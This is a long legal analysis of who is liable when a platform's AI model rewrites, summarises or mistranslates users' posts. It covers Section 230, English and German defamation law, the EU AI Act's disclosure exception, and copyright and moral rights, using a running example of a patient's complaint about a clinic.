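Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed in late 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. According to PPC Land, former customers said they had read in Google searches that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. The government had never sued the company. Wolf River blames AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results, and sued Google for defamation in March 2025.

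Baughman notes that, according to Wolf River, the summary cited sources that did not contain the accusation. This differs from O'Kroley, where the words in Google's search result came from another website. If Wolf River is right, no other information content provider supplied the accusation.

No reported ruling has yet decided whether Section 230 protects that summary. The parties spent months disputing which court should hear the case. Along with its complaint, Wolf River had sent a letter claiming $24.7 million in damages for 2024. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a federal judge ruled in January 2026 that Google had therefore known what was at stake and had asked too late to move the case out of state court. Mealey's, in *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (2026), confirms that the case returned to state court.

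A Delaware case concerns a chatbot rather than a summary of search results. The activist Robby Starbuck, Baughman's client, says that Google's Bard produced false accusations of sexual assault against him. Claims Journal (2026) reports that on 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams acknowledged "a new frontier for defamation law" and refused to dismiss his claims, which he still has to prove. Germany has moved faster on search summaries. PPC Land reports that in May 2026 a Munich court held Google directly responsible for false statements in AI Overviews and issued a preliminary injunction.

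X users often publicly ask Grok whether another user's post is true. Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'*, argues that X has a strong claim to protection for a fake video that someone else made and uploaded, but a weaker one for Grok's statement that the video is real, because that statement is new information from X's own service. Villanueva wrote in April 2026 that no court had set out a clear rule for such answers.

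He finds a useful comparison in Henderson v. The Source for Public Data, decided by the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court. The defendant had processed public records that came from other people. The court held that Section 230 did not bar claims over inaccuracies that the processing had allegedly produced.

The Henderson approach suits summaries well because it can distinguish a summary that introduces an error from one that only rewords the post. If Grok's summary stated that the patient "says the clinic billed them twice", it would report an accusation the patient never made, and the error would come from the processing. If it stated that the patient suspected a double bill, the words would still be new, but the clinic would have no better complaint about the summary than about the original post. A rule that attributes all new words to the platform would treat both summaries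 the same way.

### Fault, falsity and damage

Without Section 230, the clinic would still have to prove that the accusation was false and defamatory, that the platform was at fault, and that the clinic suffered damage. If the clinic did bill the patient twice, version C is true and the claim fails, even though the model had no basis for removing the patient's doubt. Lost customers might be evidence of damage, as Wolf River hopes, but the clinic would have to show that it lost them because of the sentence.

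Fault is probably the hardest of these for AI-written text, because it usually depends on what somebody knew or should have known. Bouck included a claim that Meta had knowingly aided a fraud. Meta said it relied heavily on automated review and had not known what was in the ads. Seeborg found this "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use software to review them. He thought the ads were so absurd that a jury could infer Meta's knowledge from their passing review. He also thought Meta might have known even earlier, when a scammer asked the tool for an ad with a celebrity, a secret chat room and enormous returns.

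Tushnet, in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, objects that Meta had no specific knowledge, and that the ruling penalises a company for reviewing ads automatically instead of not at all. She adds that if the ads were ridiculous enough to prove Meta's knowledge, the investors will find it harder to show that anyone reasonably relied on them. Goldman thinks Seeborg should have treated the question of when a machine "knows" something far more carefully.

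Version C is not absurd on its face, so the clinic could not simply copy the investors' argument. It could argue that the model received the words "I can't prove it" and deleted them. Under Seeborg's reasoning about prompts, that might be evidence that the platform knew its user was unsure, but not that it knew the accusation was false. A negligence argument seems more promising because it would concern how the company tested and instructed its model, and a judge would not have to decide what software can know.

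A platform that loses Section 230 immunity because the words are its own might claim that the First Amendment protects them as its speech. The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks this protection should follow, but cites an August 2026 ruling on California's law about addictive feeds as a reason to doubt that courts will agree.

### Early appeals and the cost of defence

Until August 2026, platforms in the western states could argue that they were entitled to appeal immediately when a judge refused them Section 230 protection. Meta tried this in litigation over whether its services are addictive and harm young people. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), in an opinion by Judge Nguyen.

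In federal courts, a party normally has to wait for the final judgment before appealing. A few rulings, such as a refusal of immunity from being sued, can be appealed earlier because a later appeal could not put them right. To claim this immunity, Meta relied on Section 230's words that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state laws. Judge Nguyen read those words as specifying which state laws the statute overrides. When Congress wants to spare defendants a trial, she wrote, it does so explicitly, and she cited an antitrust provision that mentions the cost and burden of discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. Section 230 is therefore a defence to liability, not an immunity from suit, although the court admitted it had used the word "immunity" loosely in the past.

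Nguyen added that a judge cannot separate the Section 230 question from the merits, because answering it requires examining each claim and its factual allegations. This resembles Judge McKeown's observation in Roommates.com that the material-contribution test mixes immunity with liability, but Nguyen did not treat the overlap as a fault.

A platform can still win early. Suddeth lost because the complaint blamed the scammers for the content. But a clinic that sues over version C will allege that the platform changed the post. If the judge thinks this might defeat the Section 230 defense, the platform will have to go through discovery and perhaps a trial before it can appeal as of right. It can ask the trial judge for permission to appeal sooner, as Meta did unsuccessfully for another group of claims.

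Writing for EFF, Cope (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that small services will also have to pay to fight lawsuits that Section 230 would ultimately defeat, and will take down users' speech to avoid them. EPIC, an American privacy group, explains the court's opposing concern that a case could become longer and more expensive if parties could appeal every ruling separately. Meta's appeal took place alongside thousands of pending lawsuits.

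The ruling probably changed the law less than Cope's criticism suggests. The Ninth Circuit had never decided the question, and the Tenth Circuit, the only other appeals court to address it directly, had reached the same answer in 2016. The ruling does make the uncertainty about rewriting more expensive, because for now almost any AI rewrite is the kind of close case that Kozinski wanted to spare websites. A platform that keeps both versions of a post could at least show a judge cheaply what its model had changed.

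### Bills in Congress

In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed excluding generative AI from Section 230. Reason opposes this, arguing that responsibility depends on the application, the user's request and the company's safeguards, and that small companies might abandon useful tools. The Senate Commerce Committee returned to the statute on 18 March 2026, when *Prepared Written Testimony of Matthew Bergman* (2026) urged it to consider reforms to protect children. The proposed exclusion had not become law by August 2026. That month, the Ninth Circuit listed the statute's exceptions, which cover federal crimes, intellectual property, communications privacy and sex trafficking, but not AI.

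The effect on rewriting would depend largely on how Congress defined the excluded material. If an exclusion covered any text that a generative model had edited, a platform could lose protection for the patient's whole post because it had corrected "clinc". An exclusion limited to what the model added would not affect version A, but it might also fail to cover version C, where the model added nothing.

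A sunset, which would set an expiration date for all of Section 230, would go much further. After that date, the platform would lose its federal protection for the patient's careful draft as well as for the rewrite, and courts would treat it more like a newspaper or broadcaster. Unless Congress replaced the statute, services could again face the choice they faced after Stratton Oakmont in 1995, between leaving their boards unmoderated and risking liability for everything on them.

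## Editor: control over wording and responsibility for it

Newspapers and broadcasters are liable for what they publish partly because somebody there edits it. In law, someone is an editor mainly if they control what a statement contains and decide to publish it. A newspaper editor who shortens a reader's letter and prints it does both. A platform can use a model to change every word of a post, but perhaps nobody who works there will ever read the result or decide to publish it, so it is less clear that anybody there is editing.

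### What makes someone an editor

English law defines "editor" for defamation cases in section 1 of the Defamation Act 1996, *Responsibility for publication*. The section gives a defence to people who played a minor part in publishing a statement. A defendant must show that they were not the statement's author, editor or publisher, that they took reasonable care, and that they had no reason to believe they were contributing to a defamatory publication.

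| Role | Definition in the 1996 Act | Who fits if a platform publishes version C without asking? |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The originator of the statement, unless that person did not intend to publish it at all | Arguably the platform, because the patient originated a different statement |
| Editor | Someone with editorial or equivalent responsibility for the statement's content or for the decision to publish it | The platform, if controlling the words makes it responsible for them |
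| Publisher | A business that issues material to the public and issues the statement in the course of that business | Possibly the platform, unless an exception applies |

The definition of an editor is partly circular, since it depends on "editorial or equivalent responsibility", but it is also broad. Responsibility for either the content or the decision to publish is enough. A platform that publishes every post automatically might argue that it never decides to publish anything, but it could still be an editor because it changes the wording.

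The Act exempts anyone who is only involved in operating a system or service that makes a statement available electronically. That fairly describes a platform that stores the patient's draft, but a platform that replaces the draft with "The clinic billed me twice" has done more than make a statement available. Read literally, the word "only" would also deny the exemption to a platform that corrected "clinc" to "clinic". A court could avoid that result by asking who was responsible for the statement's content, since correcting the spelling doesn't change the claim about the clinic.

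Under the EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive, which regulates broadcasters and video services, editorial responsibility means effective control over which programmes a service offers and how it organises them in a schedule or catalogue. The European Media Freedom Act of 2024 has nearly the same definition and extends it to the press. Neither definition mentions wording. Under both, a broadcaster can have editorial responsibility for a programme without being liable for it under national law.

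A platform that rewrote every post and published all of them would probably count as an editor in England but probably not under these EU definitions, because it would control the words without selecting the posts. The Directive assumes that a video-sharing platform can organise users' videos by algorithm without having editorial responsibility for them. However, the preamble to the Media Freedom Act accepts that a platform may exercise editorial control over a section of its service. A page of news summaries that the platform chooses and writes might be such a section, but a rewrite button probably isn't.

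The difference could affect the hosting exemption, because recital 18 of the DSA also refers to editorial responsibility. A platform would gain little by borrowing the narrower media-law meaning and arguing that it never selected the patient's post. The recital gives editorial responsibility as one example of information that comes from the provider, so the platform would still have to explain how version C came from the patient.

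### Moderation and proofreading in England

Website operators have a further defence under section 5 of the *Defamation Act 2013* if they show that they did not post the statement. A claimant can defeat this defence by showing that they could not identify the person who posted the statement, that they sent the operator a notice of complaint, and that the operator did not respond as the regulations require. The defence also fails if the operator acted with malice. Moderation alone does not defeat it, so an English site can remove insults without taking on the liability that Stratton Oakmont once imposed in America.

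The Act does not define moderation, and a platform could argue that softening a post counts as moderation. But the rule protects moderation of statements "posted on it by others". If the patient posted a suspicion and the model turned it into an accusation, the platform still has to show that it did not post the accusation.

A court has a good reason to insist on that. If the clinic has enough information to sue the patient, the operator keeps the defence even if it ignores the clinic's notice. So if a court treated the patient as having posted version C, the clinic could sue only the patient, who never said what the clinic is complaining about.

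Under section 10 of the same Act, a court can hear a defamation claim against someone who was not the author, editor or publisher only if it is not reasonably practicable to sue one of those people. The 1996 definitions of those terms apply here too. The clinic can therefore sue a platform if it was an editor, but otherwise only if it is not reasonably practicable to sue the people who fit the definitions.

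The English case closest to version A concerned LabourHome, a political blog run by Alex Hilton where Labour Party supporters could post articles. In April 2007 a user described Johanna Kaschke, who had sought a parliamentary nomination, as a former suspect in connection with the Baader-Meinhof terrorist group. Kaschke sued Hilton for libel. He relied on Regulation 19, the British version of the hosting exemption, and asked the court to end the case without a trial. He said he had first read the post when Kaschke emailed him in August and had removed it the same day.

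Hilton admitted that when he promoted a post to the site's home page, he sometimes corrected its spelling and grammar. Stadlen (2010), in *Kaschke v Gray & Anor*, wrote that this "arguably goes beyond mere storage of information". Regulation 19 protects a service that consists of storage, and Hilton's lawyer had conceded that this meant storage only. On that strict reading, a platform that corrected "clinc" could lose the exemption for the patient's post.

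The case is weak authority for that conclusion. Stadlen decided only that Hilton's defence might fail at trial, and did not think it likely would. The remark about spelling concerned other posts, since Hilton denied changing this one. A year later, the EU's Court of Justice accepted in L'Oréal that a host may do rather more than store what it receives, so the lawyer seems to have conceded too much.

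More usefully, Stadlen held that a court should ask what the operator did with the particular post that contained the defamatory words. Hilton's work on the home page clearly went beyond storage, but that did not deprive him of protection for a post he had left alone. This approach helps a person who occasionally corrects an article, but it offers little to a platform whose model processes every post. Such a platform would presumably regain the defence for a particular post if it had a record showing that the model had left that post unchanged. The operator has to prove its case, and Stadlen noted that how the site was run was largely within Hilton's own knowledge.

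### Adoption in German law

German courts ask whether a platform has adopted a user's statement as its own. Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof (BGH), has applied this test to a platform that had reworded a patient's complaint about a clinic. A person did the rewriting, but the facts are otherwise very close to the example used here.

In the BGH's *Störerhaftung des Betreibers eines Bewertungsportals* (2017), a patient developed life-threatening sepsis after nasal septum surgery at a private clinic. The patient later wrote on a review portal that a standard procedure had led to septic complications, that the staff had been overwhelmed, and that police and prosecutors had searched the practice and seized files. The clinic's lawyers demanded that the portal remove the review. Without consulting the patient, the operator added the words "because of my particular constitution"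 to the sentence about complications and deleted the reference to seized files. It then told the clinic about both changes and said that no others seemed necessary.

Under the BGH's test, a platform adopts a statement if it has visibly accepted responsibility for the content, judged objectively and in light of all the circumstances. Courts should be cautious about finding adoption. The operator in this case had adopted the review because it checked the text and decided alone which parts to change, delete or keep. It was therefore directly liable, even for two criticisms it had left exactly as the patient wrote them, because both rested on the sentence it had altered. Neither the lack of a disclaimer nor the portal's statement that it was responsible for the reviews was enough to establish adoption.

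Both changes made the review milder. The BGH accepted that the operator had inserted words to try to compromise with the clinic, but this did not affect the outcome. An American court would probably have decided the case the other way, since the changes did not contribute to what made the review unlawful. Under the German rule, a platform whose tool softens one sentence of a user's post may become liable for the harsh sentences it leaves in.

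It is less certain that the rule covers silent rewriting. The portal's operator objected that ordinary readers could not have known about the changes. The BGH replied that telling the clinic was enough, and that where an operator tells nobody, a court has to look for signs of adoption in the statement or its presentation. Version C contains no such signs, because it looks like an ordinary post by the patient. A platform might therefore escape the rule by keeping its rewriting secret, which would be perverse. A court could avoid this result by treating version C as the platform's own statement from the start, so that it would not need to find adoption.

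### German rulings on AI text

Regional courts in Germany have used both routes for text that a model wrote. In August 2025, the Grok account on X replied to a user with a list of organisations it described as heavily dependent on state funding. The list included the campaigning association Campact, with the claim that a large share of its income came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money. The Hamburg regional court banned the claim by interim injunction, holding that the account's operator had at least adopted Grok's statements by presenting them on the account (LG Hamburg, 2025).

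The court explained this in two sentences, and the operator had submitted nothing to show that the claim was true, so the ruling is a weak basis for a general rule. Adoption is also a slightly odd description, because nobody else had made the statement first. The court's reply to a different defence is more useful. It thought that readers do not discount what Grok writes merely because software wrote it, since Grok describes its answers as based on facts.

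The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews contains much fuller reasoning. Two related publishing companies complained about the overview that appeared when someone searched for one company's name with the German word for "scam", a combination that Google's autocomplete suggested. The overview began by answering "Yes", then listed the features of the alleged scam and advised readers what to do. The first source it gave was a law firm's warning about a different business, and that warning did not mention the publishers.

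Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information automatically, and so was liable only if it failed to act after being told of an obvious violation. LG München I (2026) disagreed, treated the overview as Google's own statement and held that the hosting exemption did not apply. The overview summarised the search results in its own words and under its own headings and, above all, made claims that none of the linked pages contained. The court attributed these claims to Google because Google had introduced the AI and alone had influence over its algorithms.

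Google also said that readers could check the links and knew AI answers need checking. The court compared the overview to a newspaper headline that people read without reading the article. A publisher can be liable for such a headline if it makes sense by itself. That comparison would count heavily against version D, "Clinic overcharges patients", even though readers could open the patient's careful post with one click.

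Two of the court's other reasons fit version C well. First, Google could have compared the overview with its sources without contacting their writers, and a platform can compare version C with the patient's draft far more easily. Second, the court worried that the publishers might have no remedy if Google were not liable, because they could not sue the linked websites over claims those websites had never made. The clinic could face the same problem over version C.

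The ruling is less helpful for assessing a faithful rewrite such as Version B. One of the court's reasons was that the overview was in the model's own words, which is partly true of Version B. The weightier reason was that the overview made new claims, and Version B makes none about the clinic. An overview also appears in Google's own name, whereas a rewritten post appears in the patient's.

*Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google was contesting the Munich decision in June 2026. The regional court in Aachen has since followed that decision. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes how Google's AI Mode, which writes longer answers to searches, told users that a doctor had been suspended from work and convicted of a crime, when both things had happened to another former professor. The doctor complained twice, and Google declined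 to act. In September the court banned the statements and observed that Google could have discovered the mistake by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI.

All three cases are interim rulings by regional courts, which ordered the companies to stop making the statements but did not award damages. German law allows such an order against whoever causes the harm, even without fault. A court can much more easily attribute a model's sentence to a company when the company only has to stop publishing it, so these rulings do not show that a clinic would also get damages. The result can also depend on the legal claim. According to kanzlei.biz's *LG Berlin II*, a Berlin court found that AI search results about imitation perfumes did not infringe trade marks, and it rejected an unfair competition claim because the parties were not competitors.

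### The AI Act's exception for edited text

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act covers companies that use AI to generate or manipulate text and publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They must disclose that the text is artificial unless it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper can therefore print an AI draft without a label if a journalist has checked it and the newspaper takes editorial responsibility for it.

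The duty to disclose falls on deployers, who are those using an AI system under their own authority. The Act excludes people who do so for personal, non-professional purposes, so the patient would not have to disclose using a rewrite button. A platform that rewrites posts automatically might have to, although it could argue that one person's billing dispute is not a matter of public interest. That argument would be harder to make about a summary of two hundred complaints against a hospital.

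Platforms with millions of posts may want to meet the first condition with an automated check, such as a second model that compares each rewrite with the original and blocks those that change the meaning. This is not human review, but the Act says "human review or editorial control", and the company could argue that "human" describes only the review. On that reading, automated editorial control would be enough.

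The wording permits this, but the purpose of the exception counts against it. Readers can do without a label because somebody has checked the text and answers for it. If software checking software were enough, nearly any company could avoid disclosure by adding another model. The Media Freedom Act uses the same phrase when it asks media companies that want special treatment from large platforms to declare that they do not publish AI-generated content without such control. That declaration would mean little if a filter satisfied it.

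A better reading would let automated checks form part of editorial control without replacing the people in charge of it. An editor might set the standard, test the checking model against real posts, read a sample of its decisions and deal with the doubtful ones. A rewrite that nobody has read is the difficult case. Sampling other decisions does not count as human review of that rewrite, so the company would have to rely on editorial control, and a regulator might reasonably refuse to accept that argument. The Aachen ruling does not help the company, because a court can expect a company to use its AI to investigate a complaint without accepting that the AI's approval is as good as a person's.

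The second condition should make platforms wary of relying on the exception. A platform can publish version C without a label only if someone holds editorial responsibility for it. If the platform says that it holds that responsibility, it gives the clinic an argument from recital 18 against the hosting exemption. If it says that the patient does, it has to explain how the patient was responsible for publishing a sentence they never saw. When a platform rewrites a user's words without showing them the result, adding a label may well carry less legal risk.

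### Does anybody edit when a model does the work?

A company can object to being called an editor because editing requires judgment about a particular text. A model instructed to shorten posts applies that instruction to all of them, and the engineers who wrote it have never heard of this clinic. On this view, there was no editor because neither the model nor anyone else exercised judgment about the patient's post.

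Nobody at the company decided to accuse the clinic, and that matters for fault, particularly for claims that the company knew the accusation was false. But the English definition of an editor refers to responsibility for content, and a person can be responsible for text they haven't thought about. A newspaper owner who ordered staff to cut every reader's letter to five words would be responsible for any resulting errors, even in letters the owner never read. It would be strange if replacing the staff with software removed that responsibility.

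On the competing view, the editor is whoever chose the instructions. They exercised judgment earlier and more generally, by deciding that posts should be short, which model should shorten them, and whether it could drop phrases such as "I can't prove it". The Munich court's reasoning about Google's influence over its algorithms supports this view, as does the reasoning in the EU's active-role cases about control through an algorithm. This view also puts responsibility on the only party that can change the instructions after the first complaint.

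The case for treating the company as editor is strongest when a single company builds the model, writes the instructions and publishes the results without asking anyone. It is weaker when a platform buys its model from a supplier, because the supplier's training may remove the hedges. The platform is still a better candidate for editor than the supplier, since it chose the supplier and decided to publish the output, but it may not have been able to foresee the problem. A patient who presses "Concise" has also chosen an instruction. That hardly makes the patient the editor of a sentence they did not expect, but it weakens the claim that the company alone was in charge, and the claim is weaker still if the patient approved the result.

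A rule based on instructions can also go too far, because every spelling checker follows instructions that somebody chose, and the rule would make its operator the editor of every text it checked. The rule should probably hold a company responsible only for what its instructions did to the text. The company would then be responsible as editor for the missing doubt in version C, but for nothing in version A. German law on adopting other people's statements does not limit responsibility this way, since the portal that inserted a few words became responsible for the whole complaint.

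### Editorial expression in the United States

In American constitutional cases, large platforms have argued that they do exercise editorial judgment. In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws restricting how large social networks could moderate posts. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, challenged both laws as violations of the First Amendment. The Supreme Court decided the cases together in 2024 as Moody v. NetChoice.

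Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, reasoned that a platform creates something expressive when it selects and arranges posts according to its own standards, much as a newspaper does when it chooses what to print. The First Amendment protects that activity even though the posts come from users. The Court did not decide whether the laws were valid, but sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. The majority also did not address feeds that respond only to what users do online and apply none of the platform's own standards.

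Justice Barrett, writing separately, was not sure that a human being has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners ask an AI tool to remove hateful posts and a language model decides what is hateful. Companies now raise almost the same doubt about editing. The argument is awkward for platforms. If a model's general instructions involve no editorial judgment, a platform may have trouble claiming constitutional protection for the result, but if they do, the platform can claim the protection and looks much more like an editor.

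Less than two months after Moody, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states relied on it to rule against a platform in Anderson v. TikTok. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after attempting a "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok's recommendation algorithm had shown her a video of it, and her mother sued. The court reasoned that if a platform's curation is its own expression, its recommendations are its own speech, so Section 230 did not bar claims over the recommendation. The court suggested that the result might have been different if Nylah had found the video by searching.

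Critics of Anderson object that Moody interpreted the First Amendment, not Section 230, and that the court relied on Moody for a kind of algorithm that the Supreme Court may have deliberately left aside. A more basic objection is that a platform can have protection under both laws. A newspaper expresses itself by choosing which letters to print, but the letters are still other people's words. If every editorial choice turned the material into the platform's own speech, Section 230 would protect only services that made no such choices, and Congress passed it to avoid that result. In 2025, a federal appeals court in Virginia and a New York state appeals court declined to remove Section 230 protection from recommendation algorithms, and the New York court expressly rejected Anderson's reasoning.

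This criticism is persuasive for recommendations, because the video TikTok recommended was the same video its maker had uploaded. It is much weaker for version C, because the platform changed the sentence itself, and a court could refuse immunity under the material-contribution test without relying on Anderson. A platform could still defend its rewriting as protected expression, especially against a law that banned the practice. But by raising that defence in a libel case, the platform would concede much of what the clinic needs to prove about who was speaking. Newspapers also have First Amendment protection, and they can still be liable for libel.

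## Co-author: shared wording, authorship and approval

People use "co-author" to mean a joint owner of copyright, a joint source of a statement, or a joint wrongdoer who shares liability for the harm the statement causes. The term sounds like a fairer description than "editor" of a platform whose model has changed a few words in a post, because a co-author is responsible for a text that is partly their own, while an editor can be liable for a text that somebody else wrote.

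The person who makes a statement, the owner of its copyright and the person liable for it can be different. If someone carries a placard that a friend wrote, the carrier makes the statement to everyone in the street, though the friend may own the copyright. If the placard libels a shopkeeper, the shopkeeper may be able to sue both. A platform could likewise be liable for version C, "The clinic billed me twice", without owning any of the copyright in it.

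### Who owns a rewritten post

American law defines a joint work as one prepared by two or more authors who intend to merge their contributions into a single whole. Courts set a high bar for joint authorship. Jefri Aalmuhammed, an expert on Malcolm X, advised on Spike Lee's 1992 film about him. He offered evidence that he had rewritten dialogue, created at least two scenes and directed actors on set. *Aalmuhammed v. Lee* (Kleinfeld, 2000) explains that even a valuable contribution that copyright would protect by itself does not make someone a joint author. The Ninth Circuit asked who controlled the work, whether the parties had outwardly shown an intent to be co-authors, and whether the film's appeal came from both parties' contributions and could not be divided between them. Control would often matter most, and Aalmuhammed had none because Lee was free to ignore all his suggestions.

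An AI rewrite doesn't look like a joint work, whether the patient asks for it or the platform makes it silently. A patient who uses a rewrite button has control, as Lee did, because the patient can refuse whatever the model suggests. A platform that rewrites the post silently has control, but the platform and the patient have plainly not shown any intention to write together.

English law is a little more generous to contributors. The Court of Appeal's *Martin v Kogan* (2019) concerned the screenplay of *Florence Foster Jenkins*, which the screenwriter's former partner said she had helped to create. Joint authors must collaborate on a common design, and each must contribute free and expressive choices that are not distinct from the other's. They need not have intended to be joint authors, and one of them can have the final say. But a person who only supplies editorial corrections or criticism,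 without any wider collaboration, does not qualify. The court's example was Ezra Pound, who proposed extensive deletions and revisions to T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but as a friend and critic. Version C is also the result of deletions, and the case for a shared design is weaker for a model that shortens every post than it was for Pound.

In the United States, an AI model cannot be an author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register the copyright in a picture that he said his "Creativity Machine" had made on its own, and the Copyright Office refused. *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2025 and that the Supreme Court declined without comment on 2 March 2026 to hear his appeal. The rule therefore stands, but Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines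 to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) points out that the Court could still consider the question in a later case. The law firm Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* adds that Thaler had waived any argument that he was the author himself. His case therefore does not settle how much a person has to contribute when they use AI.

The best guidance on copyright in AI-assisted work is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (January 2025), though courts do not have to follow it. The Office thinks that people who use AI to assist their own creativity keep their copyright. It thinks prompts alone do not make someone the author of the output, at least with current tools, because prompts do not control how a system expresses the user's idea. A user who supplies their own text has a stronger claim, since copyright still covers any human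 expression that readers can perceive in the result. One of the Office's examples is a story that a system converts from the first person to the third, which is quite close to what a rewriting model does.

Some people had told the Office that users become authors by accepting an output they like. The Office rejected this idea, which it called "authorship by adoption". It quoted the law professor Daniel Gervais, who compared such a user to someone who goes into a gallery hoping for a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds one.

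A single plain sentence may not be original enough for copyright, so suppose that the patient's complaint is several paragraphs long and that the model makes the same kinds of change throughout. On the Office's approach, the patient's rights would be as follows:

- In version A, the patient keeps the copyright in the whole post.
- In version B, the patient keeps the copyright in the complaint, and nobody owns the polite opening that the model added.
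- In version C, the patient keeps whatever expression survives the cuts. That may be very little, because copyright does not protect bare facts.
- In version D, the patient probably has no rights, because the headline takes the subject of the post and none of its expression.

The platform does not acquire the copyright that the patient loses. It could argue that its engineers' instructions shaped the rewrite, but those instructions are also prompts, so the Office's reasoning would apply to the platform as much as to a user. The answer could be different in the United Kingdom, where the author of a computer-generated work with no human author is the person who made the arrangements necessary to create it. The platform might then own the copyright in version D, if a headline is long enough to protect, but it is unclear how the rule applies to generative AI.

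None of this determines who is liable to the clinic. The Court of Appeal declined to make joint authorship depend on who accepts responsibility for the form of expression. A platform may therefore be at fault even if it proves that it owns no part of version C, and a patient may own the post without having accepted the accusation.

### Objecting to altered words

Copyright law in many countries also gives authors personal rights, called moral rights, which can survive a transfer of the copyright. Under Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, authors can claim authorship of their work. They also have a right of integrity, which lets them object to a distortion or other modification that would harm their honour or reputation. Correcting "clinc" could hardly harm the patient's reputation, but Version C could, because it makes a careful person look like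 someone who makes careless accusations.

The British version of this right covers additions, deletions and alterations, but it excludes translations of literary works. A patient whose post the platform mistranslates would therefore need another claim. The patient would also have to show that the post was long or original enough to be a protected work, which is difficult for most posts on social networks.

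British law has a separate right against false attribution, which protects people from being named as the author of a work they did not write. This right fits the patient's grievance better and does not depend on copyright in the draft. But version C would itself have to count as a literary work, and a court could well decide that five words are too few. The platform could also point out that the patient wrote all five of those words.

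American copyright law gives writers no general right of integrity, but the comedy group Monty Python once won something similar. In 1975 the network ABC broadcast three of the group's programmes as a ninety-minute special and cut twenty-four minutes, partly to make room for commercials. In Gilliam v. ABC, Lumbard, writing for the federal appeals court in New York, thought the group likely to win on two grounds. First, its contract with the BBC had reserved control over editing, so an unauthorised cut infringed the copyright in the scripts. Second, the cuts had misrepresented the group's work. According to Harvard's *Gilliam v. American Broadcasting Co*, the court thought ABC had presented "a mere caricature of their talents" as Monty Python's work.

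The second ground is weaker today. According to the law firm Finnegan, it rested on section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, a federal statute on unfair competition, because the cut programmes gave a false impression of their origin. In Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox (2003), the Supreme Court held that "origin" in that section means whoever produced the physical goods, not whoever created the ideas or expression in them. A patient in the United States would do better to argue the first ground, that the platform edited the post more than its licence allowed. The patient would still have to register the copyright before suing, which few people do for a complaint about a bill.

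That argument depends on the platform's terms. LinkedIn's *User Agreement* (2024) gives the company a licence to "use, copy, modify, distribute" and otherwise process what members post without further consent, but one of the limits on that licence concerns meaning. LinkedIn weakened this limit in November 2024, as a marked-up copy in its *California Terms of Service Report* (2025) shows. The company had promised that it would "not modify the meaning of your expression". It now says only that it will "take steps to avoid materially modifying" that meaning. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, found the weaker wording still in the version dated November 2025.

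If LinkedIn had deleted a member's doubts from a post, the member could have argued under the old wording, much as Monty Python did, that the licence did not cover the edit. LinkedIn could now reply, under the new wording, that it had tested its model and that the post was an unlucky exception.

LinkedIn's licence clause does not mention moral rights, but a platform could treat a general permission to modify posts as consent to any change. That reading seems too broad, since LinkedIn promises in the same clause to take steps to protect a post's meaning. National law may also limit such consent. France does not let authors give up their moral rights, and British law normally requires a signed waiver, though it leaves some room for informal ones.

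### What approval changes

Moral rights concern what the platform owes the patient. The patient's approval matters much more to the clinic's claim, which depends on who made the accusation. The table applies if version C is false and defamatory and the patient's careful draft was lawful.

| How readers came to see version C | Who asserts it? | Whom can the clinic sue? | Who should bear the loss? |
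|---|---|---|---|
| The patient read it and accepted it | The patient | The patient, and the platform if no safe harbour or other defence protects it | Mostly the patient |
| The patient clicked through without reading | The patient, as far as readers can tell | The same | Both, depending on how clearly the platform showed the change |
| The platform changed the post silently | The platform | The platform | The platform |
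| The platform mistranslated the post for readers | The platform | The platform | The platform |

A patient who reads "The clinic billed me twice" and posts it has made that claim, whoever suggested the wording. The patient knows better than anyone how weak the evidence is. If the patient had asked for more forceful wording, it would be hard to blame the platform for much.

A patient who doesn't read the rewrite has a better excuse than one who does, but it is useful against the platform rather than the clinic. Readers see an accusation under the patient's name and can't tell that the patient skipped the preview. In England, the patient could not easily claim a minor part in the publication, because the 1996 Act treats anyone responsible for the decision to publish as an editor. In the United States, the clinic would have to prove fault, but posting an accusation against a named business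 without reading it looks careless.

The patient whose post the platform changes silently has not decided to publish version C. Accepting terms that let a company edit posts is different from approving a particular edit, though the platform might argue that the patient agreed to its edits by accepting the terms. ABC made a similar argument against Monty Python, whose British representative had known that about twenty-four minutes of each special would go to commercials. Lumbard replied that knowing the length of the cuts did not prove that she had approved them. The group did not learn what ABC had removed until nearly two months after the broadcast. The ruling was about licences, but its reasoning applies fairly well to responsibility for a statement.

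If the patient discovers version C and leaves it online for months, the clinic can argue that the patient has adopted it, especially if they repeat it in replies. A patient who complains to the platform but cannot get the original restored should not be open to that argument, though deleting the post would be safer.

Suppose the patient writes in Spanish and the platform mistranslates the post, showing English readers version C. Spanish readers still see the doubts. A label such as "Translated automatically" helps the patient because it shows English readers that the wording is not the patient's, but it also identifies the platform as the source. The platform could argue that the patient knew it translated posts, but a patient who expects a translation does not necessarily expect it to leave out "I can't prove it".

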